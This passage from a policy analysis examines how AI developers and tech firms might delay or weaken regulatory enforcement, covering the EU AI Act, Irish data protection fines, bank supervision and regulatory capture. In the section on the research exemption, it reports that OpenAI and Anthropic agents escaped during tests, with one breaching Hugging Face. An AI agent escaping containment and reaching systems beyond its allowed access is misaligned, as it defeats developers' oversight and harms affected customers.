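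Henning suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report incidents narrowly. A narrow reading is a legal position rather than stalling, though it left the AI Office without a formal report for about four months. In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, so a similar omission since then would be harder to excuse.

Comparing reply times to two sets of requests could show whether OpenAI or Anthropic answers friendlier regulators faster. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies demands for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Axios. The EU AI Office's requests went to the same companies in the same month and covered much of the same subject. Neither set of reply dates is public. In 2023 OpenAI answered the Irish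 data protection authority within two weeks, but those questions concerned a single data breach.

Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA this spring, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A scheduling conflict could explain a single declined meeting.

A regulator may also fail to notice that an answer is partial. The Future Society and other groups complain in an open letter, reported by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Until it does, a provider could hide more in a prompt, well-organised reply than in a late one.

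### The dispute over the research exemption

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Both companies' agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

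An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The Commission made a broader argument to Soares in September, saying that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the AI Office could ask whether the company had assessed the danger of the test beforehand, without having to show that an escape affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

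The argument about risk assessment looks stronger than the comparison with a virus. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and an accident is not a release, however much harm it does. Article 2 denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory. The risk assessment argument is stronger because the Commission can ask how the company managed risk during development if it later sells the model. That argument is weakest for a model that never reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

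An assessor should first establish whether each model was on the EU market on the day of the incident, because the exemption, as worded, covers only the period before release. Euronews reported that the incidents came before the models' release in the EU. The answer could differ between models, because two OpenAI models powered the agent that breached Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

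The legal uncertainty may outlast this case. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

Outside lawyers have argued for the exemption, but so far there is no public sign that either company has relied on it. If one does, it will raise a serious legal question, but it can still supply the facts while reserving its position, so that the office can continue its work. Refusing to supply them until the Court of Justice rules could delay the investigation for years and would look much more like stalling.

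If OpenAI told the AI Office that the Act did not cover the Hugging Face breach, it would also have to explain why it had reported the breach to the office. A company can, however, notify a regulator as a precaution without accepting that the law applies.

### Arranging a business to fall outside the Act

Some companies may try to avoid a case altogether. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and sorts it into three tiers. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent and make economic sense for the company.

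In the first tier, a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope. It might keep a product away from the EU market, or add a human who signs off on the output so that the system no longer counts as autonomous. The sign-off may not make anyone safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified.

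The second tier covers exemptions, such as those for open-source models and for models used only for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare the research exemption to the one in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year.

A company in the third tier accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under US environmental rules. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

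The taxonomy lists things to look for. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act when they wrote, and based most of their cases on other industries. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. A few hundred thousand euros would not motivate OpenAI or Anthropic to try avoision, but the prospect of a delayed release might.

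An argument that the summer's tests were exempt would belong to the second tier, but it would be a poor example of avoision, because developers have to test their models and don't arrange for an agent to escape to qualify for an exemption. It would be more concerning if a developer kept a model officially "in testing" for many months while its staff used it for ordinary work. Usage logs and internal announcements would be better evidence of this than the model's label.

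First-tier conduct can have a good explanation too. Anthropic's security limits on Mythos Preview also largely kept the model out of the EU market. An assessor should ask whether the company applied the same limits in countries with weaker rules. If it did, security is the more likely reason.

### Disputes over competence and promises to end a case

A company that thinks the wrong authority is judging it has good reason to object, and should do so early. OpenAI raised this objection almost eight months before the Italian fine, which is more consistent with a real objection than with one saved for later.

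Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a developer in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk can offer to reduce it. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter, which may lead to a safer model without years of litigation.

Ireland's handling of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows that a company's commitment can stop a practice quickly without settling whether it was lawful. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and the case ended in early September when X made the commitment permanent. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into whether the use of such posts had been lawful.

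Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that AI providers can say they have fixed a problem, or have shut down one model and are using another. Such a claim may be true and still leave the regulator with nothing to inspect. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Comparing the day OpenAI learns of its next incident with the day it tells the AI Office will test that promise. A binding commitment with dates is much harder to use for delay than a blog post, because the regulator can punish a breach without reopening the whole case.

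### Appeals and the Amazon fine

In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million over its targeted advertising. Amazon challenged the decision and did not have to pay while the courts considered it. The country's administrative tribunal upheld the fine in March 2025, more than three and a half years later.

A higher court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine on the company's second appeal because the authority had made a legal error. If Amazon had stopped after losing its first appeal, it would have paid the fine under a defective decision. Yet someone judging the first appeal when it failed could easily have called it a delaying tactic, because Amazon had kept the money while the case was pending.

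The result does not show why Amazon appealed. At an interest rate of 3%, keeping €746 million for a year is worth about €22 million, which could cover large legal fees. A company could therefore appeal mainly for the delay and still win. The annulment also does not show that Amazon's advertising was lawful, since a regulator can make a mistake in a decision against a company that did break the law.

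The merits of the appeal are therefore a better guide than its length. An assessor should read the grounds of appeal and ask whether a court could reasonably have accepted them when the company filed them. Adjournments are also informative if the court record shows who asked for them. A court can limit the harm from delay without taking away the right to appeal, for example by requiring a guarantee, as the Court of Rome did with OpenAI. A guarantee protects the state against non-payment, but the company still benefits from the delay unless the fine accrues interest.

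### The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties

A company can also gain time by persuading legislators to postpone the date a law begins to apply. This differs from stalling in the strict sense because no regulator has a decision to hold up yet, and the legislators decide in public. It can have a much larger effect, since it delays every case under the law at once.

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and education. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Meta, the French developer Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML were among the companies that asked for a delay, and Sweden's prime minister also called for a pause. Companies complained that the rules were complex and that the guidance and technical standards they needed were not ready.

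The Commission at first refused to pause the AI Act, saying "we have legal deadlines established in a legal text" (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). In September 2025 an official told members of the European Parliament that there would be no overall moratorium, despite a growing number of calls for one (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*).

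Two months later the Commission proposed a more limited postponement as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It pointed out that the technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. The proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, also mentions further measures to "address the concerns raised by stakeholders". The Parliament and the Council passed the change in 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* contains the legal text. The main high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

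The companies had a real reason to want a delay. The standards are supposed to set out how to build and document a compliant system, and a company that has to guess may do expensive work twice. The missing standards and authorities would probably have justified some delay even without lobbying. It is harder to say how much the lobbying added, because the Commission changed its position after months of pressure but also after it was clear that the standards would be late.

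Companies also help to write these standards through the European standards bodies. If a company said it needed more time because the standards were late, committee records may show whether its representatives helped to finish them or slowed them down. Its conduct before December 2027 will also be evidence. A company that needed the time should be testing its systems and preparing its documents, while one that mainly wanted to avoid the rules is more likely to ask for another extension.

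Alphabet, Meta and Mistral won more time for high-risk systems, but the postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its powers over the companies' models on 2 August 2026, as planned.

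## Measuring how much enforcement is lost

A company that ends up with a slower or more lenient regulator may escape a penalty, pay it years later, or change its product anyway. Measuring what the public lost would require comparing what that regulator did with what another would have done. Since the alternative can't be observed, the evidence is indirect. Ireland's record shows how the authority that leads many cases involving large technology companies has handled them. American bank supervision shows how differently two regulators can treat the same firm under the same rules. Neither measures the loss for AI developers, but a simple calculation can show which weaknesses in enforcement matter most.

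### What Ireland has fined and collected

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed more in fines than any other data protection authority in Europe but has collected almost none of the money. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) put Ireland's total at €3.5 billion by January 2025, the highest in its survey. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a table of every fine and its status, lists €4.04 billion in fines by 20 April 2026, with about €20 million collected.

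The privacy group noyb, which has brought many of the complaints against Meta, said in 2025 that only 0.6% of the Irish fines had been collected. This matches official figures from the previous year, when The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024) reported that the authority had received €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion it imposed between 2020 and October 2024. The share has since fallen to about 0.4%. In September 2026, after a new fine on Google, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that barely €20 million had been paid of about €4.5 billion imposed.

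noyb concluded that Ireland had in effect not enforced the GDPR against large US technology companies. The percentage alone does not support that. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the authority cannot collect while an appeal is pending. In the April table, eleven fines on technology companies, worth €4.02 billion, were under appeal. Only two technology fines had been paid: €17 million by Meta and €450,000 by Twitter. The banks, councils, universities and other mostly Irish organisations in the same table had paid about 80% of their €3.3 million. If the authority had never fined a technology company, its collection rate would look excellent.

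Year-by-year figures can also be misread. The Journal (2024) reported that €75,000 of the €785,000 in fines imposed in 2020 had been paid, but the authority's table lists all six of that year's fines as collected. The first fine of 2020 was €75,000, so the newspaper's figure probably covers only payments received during that year.

The large total of Irish fines is also weak evidence of strict enforcement. Ireland leads the cases against Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft because their EU headquarters are there, so even a lenient Irish authority would probably impose larger fines than a strict one in a country without such headquarters. A low rate of fines is not limited to Ireland, since noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* describes the EU as a whole. None of the Irish fines so far concerns the training of a generative AI model.

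### How long Irish cases take

The cases below come from the table of fines, the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* and its announcements of the fines on Meta and Google (Data Protection Commission 2024, 2026). Where the authority gives no start date, the inquiry number is a rough guide because it appears to contain the year and month the inquiry opened.

| Case | Inquiry began | Decision | Fine | What happened next |
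|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | December 2018 | August 2021 | €225 million | Appeal still pending in April 2026 |
| Meta, breach affecting 29 million accounts | Late 2018 | December 2024 | €251 million | Appeal still pending in April 2026 |
| TikTok, transfers of data to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | €530 million | Appeal still pending in April 2026 |
| Google, location data | February 2020 | September 2026 | €403 million | Google went to court in November 2026 |
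| Meta, a user's request for his own data | After a complaint in 2018 | None by May 2026 | Up to €430 million proposed | Meta's challenge to the draft failed |
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board, breach | July 2019 | June 2025 | €125,000 | Paid after a court confirmed it in December 2025 |

Ten of the thirteen technology fines in the April table have an inquiry number. Judging by those numbers, the inquiries took between 19 months and just over six years to reach a decision, with a median of about three years.

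The delays may not be entirely the companies' fault, because Irish cases have also taken years when the organisation had no obvious commercial reason to stall. The Dublin education board accepted every finding in the authority's draft, apologised and fixed its systems, but its case still took almost six years. In a case about a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory, the authority opened its inquiry in October 2019 and issued a draft decision in December 2025. The authority had 295 staff and a budget of €29 million in 2025, and complaints and other new cases rose by 45% that year.

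The user's complaint against Meta shows how an assessor can break down a delay by cause. The authority issued its preliminary draft in October 2025, seven years after the complaint. Meta challenged the draft in December, and the High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). The challenge took up about five months of the roughly eight-year delay. Meta may have slowed the case in other ways, but only the correspondence would show whether it did.

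After a decision, most of the delay comes from the companies and the courts. In April 2026, WhatsApp's appeal had been pending for more than four and a half years, partly because Irish law on such appeals is unsettled. In a case brought by LinkedIn, the High Court was still hearing arguments in December 2025 about how closely a court should review a fine and whether the company may introduce new evidence. Meta had also persuaded the High Court to pause one of its appeals until an EU court decided a related case. The Court of Appeal overturned the pause in May 2025, ruling that judges should pause proceedings only sparingly.

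An appeal can delay the remedy as well as the payment. The Irish authority had ordered TikTok to stop sending European users' data to China unless it complied with the law within six months. TikTok argued that it would have to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars before a court had ruled on its appeal. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the order, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers and helped get the appeal heard quickly. The authority appealed that decision, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

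### When other authorities object

If other authorities object to the lead authority's draft and no agreement is reached, the European Data Protection Board decides. Business Post's *Irish data watchdog increases fines on Meta to €390m* reported that the Irish authority raised its fines after the Board rejected its draft decisions. The dates fit that account. The authority's annual report dates the Board's decisions to 5 December 2022, and its table dates the €390 million decision to 31 December. To measure how much the objections added to the fines, a researcher needs the range of fines proposed in the Irish draft, which the Board's decision should record.

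The Board had also told Ireland's authority to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The authority went to the EU's General Court, arguing that the Board had no power to order new investigations, and lost in January 2025. It spent about two years resisting a wider inquiry into companies it supervises, though its objection to the Board's powers may have been sincere.

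Some objections are resolved without such a dispute. Two authorities objected to the draft decision that led to Meta's €17 million fine, and IAPP's *Irish DPC fines Meta 17M euros over 2018 data breaches* reported that the regulators reached a consensus after further discussion. In 2025, one authority objected to a draft decision about Microsoft, and Ireland revised it.

This system gives some protection against a lenient lead authority, but only once there is a draft, because the other authorities cannot increase a fine that nobody has proposed. In 2025 Ireland closed 208 cross-border complaints, of which 163 ended in amicable settlements and six in decisions. A settlement can suit someone who only wants a copy of their data, but is much less suitable for a complainant who wants a ruling. According to Ekō's *Ireland’s data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*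 (2026), a Norwegian who had complained about Meta in 2024 was asked in April 2026 to consider settling, and refused. Ekō is a campaign group and tells the complainant's side.

### Results without a fine

Ireland has had more effect on AI products through negotiation and one court action than through its fines.

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024). In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, which the Board issued in December. Meta planned to begin training on 27 May 2025, so the pause lasted about eleven and a half months.

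By then, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had given users longer notice and an easier form for objecting, removed identifying details from some data, and added filters to the training data and the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum seems to overstate the change when it writes that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal. Meta still trains on adults' public posts unless they object or make the posts private, which was the most disputed part of the plan.

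Ireland also shares the credit for the pause with others. Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* reported that noyb had complained to about ten national authorities on 6 June, eight days before the pause was announced, and that Meta also wanted time to answer requests from the UK regulator. The lead authority was therefore negotiating while several others had complaints pending.

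The 2024 court action over Grok was faster. On 8 August, the day the Data Protection Commission made its urgent application, X agreed to suspend its use of public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X later made the commitment permanent. The Data Protection Commission (2024) noted that no lead authority had used the power to make such an application before.

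The promise covered about twelve weeks of data, and X had already been using the posts for that long. At the end of 2025 the authority was still gathering information for its inquiry into whether such training is lawful.

OpenAI's dealings with the authority over ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for a user, were more routine. OpenAI told the authority about the product in February 2025 and demonstrated its safeguards. The authority asked for clearer information, OpenAI rewrote its help page and the notices that new users see, and the product launched in the EU in July. The changes were useful but small, and any regulator that OpenAI wanted to keep on good terms with could probably have obtained them.

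### Two supervisors for the same bank

Comparing Ireland with stricter authorities is difficult because they deal with different companies. American banking allows a better comparison because federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow a timetable, which prevents banks from choosing the more lenient examiner and supervisors from choosing the healthier banks.

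Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same banks. Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5. In an earlier version of the article, from April 2013, Agarwal and colleagues report results for 1996 to 2010:

- Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%. Among banks that the Federal Reserve shared with a state, the split was 73% to 27%.
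- For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%.
- State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades.
- After a federal examination, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits. Their lending did not grow more slowly.

The gap may understate the real difference. Some banks began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal examination.

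It is harder to say which supervisor was right, because a strict examiner can be too strict. But states with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and banks that state supervisors had rated much more leniently than federal ones were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of becoming a "problem bank". Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove causation, but another comparison supports their reading. Both supervisors had examined the banks every year before the rotation began. Afterwards, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, which suggests that halving the strict supervisor's visits made supervision more lenient overall.

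The leniency seems to have had ordinary causes, as state supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and in states that spent less on training examiners. The 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues said that regulatory capture explained some of the differences between states, but the later version found no support for corruption or for officials going easy on banks that might hire them. When the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent comments on the draft, two of the draft's four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks. Because the Federal Reserve was one of the stricter supervisors, this is a reason to check the findings, but not enough to dismiss them.

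Banks could not choose their supervisor under the rotation, so it shows that one supervisor was more lenient but does not measure what firms gained by choosing a lenient one. The evidence on choice is mostly individual cases, such as the moves by AIG and Countrywide to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide moved in 2007 after one of its supervisors began to look harder at its property valuations and the other criticised a risky type of mortgage. These cases are well known because the firms later got into trouble, and firms that switched and did well attract fewer official inquiries. Agarwal and colleagues provide some broader evidence, finding that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its supervisor was.

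### What the bank evidence says about AI

Europe's data protection authorities also apply the same law in many countries, and they probably do not all enforce it equally strictly. The causes of leniency may be similar too, since Ireland has jobs and tax revenue at stake in the companies it supervises, much as a state does in its local banks. An assessor therefore has reason to check whether Ireland is lenient, but these stakes are not evidence that it is.

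The percentages for banks do not apply to data protection. A bank examiner rates every bank on a fixed timetable, while a data protection authority decides a handful of large cases a year, and two such authorities rarely judge the same conduct. Multiplying an Irish fine by 62/38 would therefore not show what a stricter authority would have imposed.

For AI models, researchers could make a comparison closer to the bank one. AISI and CAISI have both tested models from the same developers. If each published its findings on the same version of a model, outsiders could see whether one regularly found fewer problems. Both would need the same time and access, with safeguards either on or off for both, because a tester with two days and an ordinary account will find less, however strict it is, than one with a month and the safeguards off.

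### A deterrence calculation

A company deciding whether to risk breaking a rule cares about the penalty it can expect, which is usually much less than the maximum. A simple estimate is:

expected penalty = chance of a decision × chance that it survives appeal × fine ÷ (1 + r)^years

Here "years" is the time between the conduct and the payment, and r is the yearly return the company can earn on the money until then. Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of €50 billion and faces the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of that, or €1.5 billion. All the inputs below are illustrative, and none is an estimate for a real regulator.

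| Regulator | Chance of a decision | Chance it survives appeal | Years | r | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and fast | 50% | 80% | 2 | 10% | €496 million |
| Same, but acts half as often | 25% | 80% | 2 | 10% | €248 million |
| Same, but loses more appeals | 50% | 60% | 2 | 10% | €372 million |
| Same, but takes four years longer | 50% | 80% | 6 | 10% | €339 million |
| Weak and slow | 25% | 60% | 6 | 10% | €127 million |
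| Weak and slow, lower return | 25% | 60% | 6 | 3% | €188 million |
| Weak and slow, higher return | 25% | 60% | 6 | 20% | €75 million |

With these inputs, the weak regulator deters about a quarter as much as the strong one, although both can impose the same maximum fine. Halving the chance of a decision reduces deterrence more than four extra years of delay, but the effects multiply. To match the strong regulator without becoming faster or winning more appeals, the weak one would have to reach a decision in 98% of cases or impose a fine of almost €5.9 billion, nearly four times the legal maximum.

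Delay also gives a company more time to profit from the conduct. Suppose a breach earns the developer €50 million a year until it pays the fine. Under the strong regulator, which takes two years, those earnings are worth about €87 million today, discounted at the same 10%, far less than the expected penalty of €496 million. Under the weak regulator, which takes six years, they are worth about €218 million, more than the expected penalty of €127 million, so the developer can expect to profit from the breach.

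There are several reasons not to take the results literally. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the table used the €15 million that Italy fined OpenAI instead of €1.5 billion, every expected penalty would be a hundred times smaller. The formula also leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, user lawsuits and orders to change a product. Such an order could cost a developer more than a fine. Delay is also worth less to the developer if it owes the state interest on an unpaid fine.

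The AI Act's maximum fine depends on turnover, so if a regulator uses the latest year's figure, the maximum rises as the developer grows during the investigation. If revenue grows by more than 10% a year, a later decision could mean a larger fine, even in today's money. This does not apply to time spent on appeal, when the amount is already fixed.

The chance that a fine survives appeal is the hardest input to estimate. In March 2026 courts annulled both Italy's fine on OpenAI and Luxembourg's fine on Amazon, but two cases are too few to calculate a meaningful percentage. None of Ireland's largest fines had come through an appeal by April.

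The effect of delay on a fine's value is easier to illustrate. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google is contesting a €403 million fine for conduct that began in May 2018. If Google loses and pays in 2029, eleven years after the conduct began, the fine will have cost it the equivalent of about €141 million in 2018, assuming a 10% annual return on the money.

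### One authority or twelve

The one-stop-shop also changes the chance that any authority acts. Suppose twelve authorities can each punish a company, and each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none of them acts is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 72%. A single lead authority that replaces them would have to be more than 72% likely to act to improve on this, although each of the twelve was only 10% likely to act.

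This result depends heavily on the inputs. If each authority has a 5% chance of acting, the benchmark (the chance that at least one of the twelve acts) is 46%, and at 20% it is 93%. The authorities' independence matters just as much. If the twelve form three groups of four whose members always act together, the chance that anyone acts falls from 72% to 27%. Real authorities do influence one another. In April 2023 the European Board set up a taskforce to coordinate the investigations of ChatGPT, and only Italy issued a final decision about its launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum's author recalls an official from another country saying that its own decision was ready and would appear very soon, but it has not appeared.

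The comparison also ignores the size of the fines. Twelve authorities that each have a 10% chance of imposing a fine will impose 1.2 fines on average. A lead authority with a 25% chance of acting can match their expected total if its fine is 4.8 times as large as each of theirs. That is quite plausible, since the median Irish fine on a technology company in the April table is €265 million, almost 18 times Italy's fine on OpenAI. The companies and offences differ, so this does not show that Ireland would have fined OpenAI more. But moving a case to a single authority can reduce the chance of a penalty and still increase the expected total in fines.

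For a small harm in one country, the chance that a regulator acts probably matters more than the size of the fine. For a practice that affects the whole EU, one large fine that survives appeal may be worth more than several small ones. No national regulator can step in if the AI Office does not act against a general-purpose model, so the chance that the Office acts is especially important.

### Model releases, precedents and information

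Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, about one every two and a half months. At that pace, it would release around 14 more in three years, the median length of the investigations that led to Ireland's technology fines, and more than 30 during an investigation as long as Google's. A fine at the end can still punish the company for the first version, but an order to withdraw that version would protect few people by then. An order about a practice, such as how the company collects training data, would still be useful if the company had continued the practice.

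Informal action fits this pace better. Ireland obtained X's promise on the day it went to court, and Meta's pause within about three months of hearing of the plan. An assessor should therefore record the date when users were first protected separately from the dates of the decision and the payment. Ireland's handling of Grok was among the fastest interventions in Europe in protecting users, but it has not yet led to a decision or a payment.

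But negotiated results leave the law unclear. The Irish authority says it has neither approved Meta's use of personal data for AI training nor found it compliant, and it says the same about LinkedIn, which changed its training plans in 2025. Other developers therefore can't tell whether Meta's safeguards are legally required, sufficient or more than the law demands. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 gives general criteria, but a ruling on the facts of one case would be easier to apply to the next. After each settlement, the authority also has to argue the same points again with the next company.

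The public can lose information too. The Italian order against OpenAI set out in detail what the company had and had not done before it launched ChatGPT. After the court suspended the order in March 2025, the Garante removed it from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. A settlement may never produce such an account.

Formal inquiries do not guarantee accurate information either. Throughout one inquiry, TikTok told the Irish authority that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, the month of the decision, it admitted that it had stored some there. The decision therefore dealt only with remote access from China, and the authority had to open a second inquiry into the storage. As part of that inquiry, it inspected TikTok's offices in November. In an informal review, the authority might have had to rely on TikTok's first answer alone.

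## Deciding whether the pattern is capture

A case can drag on for years because the regulator has too few staff, because the courts are slow, or because the company has influenced the people in charge. These delays look much the same from outside, but only the last kind can be capture. An assessor who calls a delay capture therefore has to prove both that there was a loss and that the company's influence caused it.

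### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily, and set a demanding standard for alleging it. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser should also provide evidence that the industry acted with this aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

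Carpenter and Moss require intent, which makes their standard stricter than the definition by Wei and colleagues, which requires only industry influence and a bad outcome. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are much more common.

They don't accept motive as proof of capture. A bitter argument between a son and his father a few days before the father's murder would make the son a suspect, but it wouldn't be enough to convict him. Benefit to an industry isn't proof either, because it can come from a mistake, a coincidence or a rule that serves everyone. They quote the economist Roger Noll's observation that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

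Even a frank document can be weaker evidence of capture than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created a railroad regulator. Olney expected the regulator to take "the business and railroad view of things". His letter, which scholars have cited ever since as evidence of capture, records only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter. A leaked email in which an AI executive expects a regulator to be lenient would have the same weakness.

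The test below follows this standard, but it separates the company's influence from the other possible causes and adds a grade.

1. State the public purpose of the rule before looking at who gained.
2. Show that the outcome departs from that purpose.
3. Identify the channel through which the company influenced the people who made or enforced the rule.
4. Rule out other explanations, or show that they account for only part of the outcome.
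5. Grade confidence in the result:
   - **Established:** documents support every earlier step.
   - **Probable:** documents show the outcome and the channel, and influence explains the outcome better than anything else.
   - **Plausible:** the outcome departs from the purpose and the company had a channel, but another explanation is just as good.
   - **Not shown:** evidence of the outcome or the channel is missing.
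   - **Ruled out:** the outcome did not depart from the purpose, or the company played no part in it.

Few cases will reach the top grade. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline market, comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find it hard to prove the industry's action and intent.

### Purpose and outcome

The easiest place to find a rule's public purpose is the law itself. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This leaves the assessor less room to choose a convenient purpose. AI policy offers many to choose from, since the people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulation. Most wanted to prevent harm, but they differed on goals such as innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty.

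A statute is a poor standard for judging capture if the industry helped to weaken it. Carpenter and Moss allow for capture of legislatures, but they consider deregulation less likely to fit their definition when voters have approved it through elections than when an agency does it alone. By that reasoning, the postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which legislators passed openly, is harder to call capture than a quiet decision by regulators not to enforce those duties would be.

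Departures from the purpose also vary in size. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* calls capture "weak" if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and "strong" if it is not. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 40. Capture that destroys 20 of the benefits is weak, because the public still gains 40, but capture that destroys 70 is strong, because the public loses 10. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. A weakly captured rule is worth repairing, while a strongly captured one may need to be replaced or abolished.

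Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors. Their examples resemble the conduct of AI developers more closely than Stigler's do. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised. Banks have also chosen their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. Preemption and forum shopping can both be forms of capture, but calling either one capture requires meeting the same standard of proof.

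### Innocent explanations that held up

Closer study has undermined some famous accounts of regulatory capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for later writers' claim that it refused because established stations wanted to keep out rivals. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

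The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a symbol of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency found that the industry did influence it, but voters and elected legislators had also pushed it toward what the industry wanted and given it aims that were hard to reconcile. Similarly, if a government expects its AI regulator to supervise companies and also help attract their investment, the regulator may be lenient even if no company has asked it to be.

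The assessor does not have to rule out every such explanation, because Carpenter and Moss's standard requires only that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A regulator can be both short of staff and under a company's influence, and the assessor then has to estimate how much each contributed.

### What experts say about channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were mostly researchers and staff of think tanks and other civil society groups, with one current and one former congressional staffer. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees looked at a list of possible channels, said which ones mattered most in AI policy and gave examples.

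| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding that steers what university labs study |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about models and their training data |
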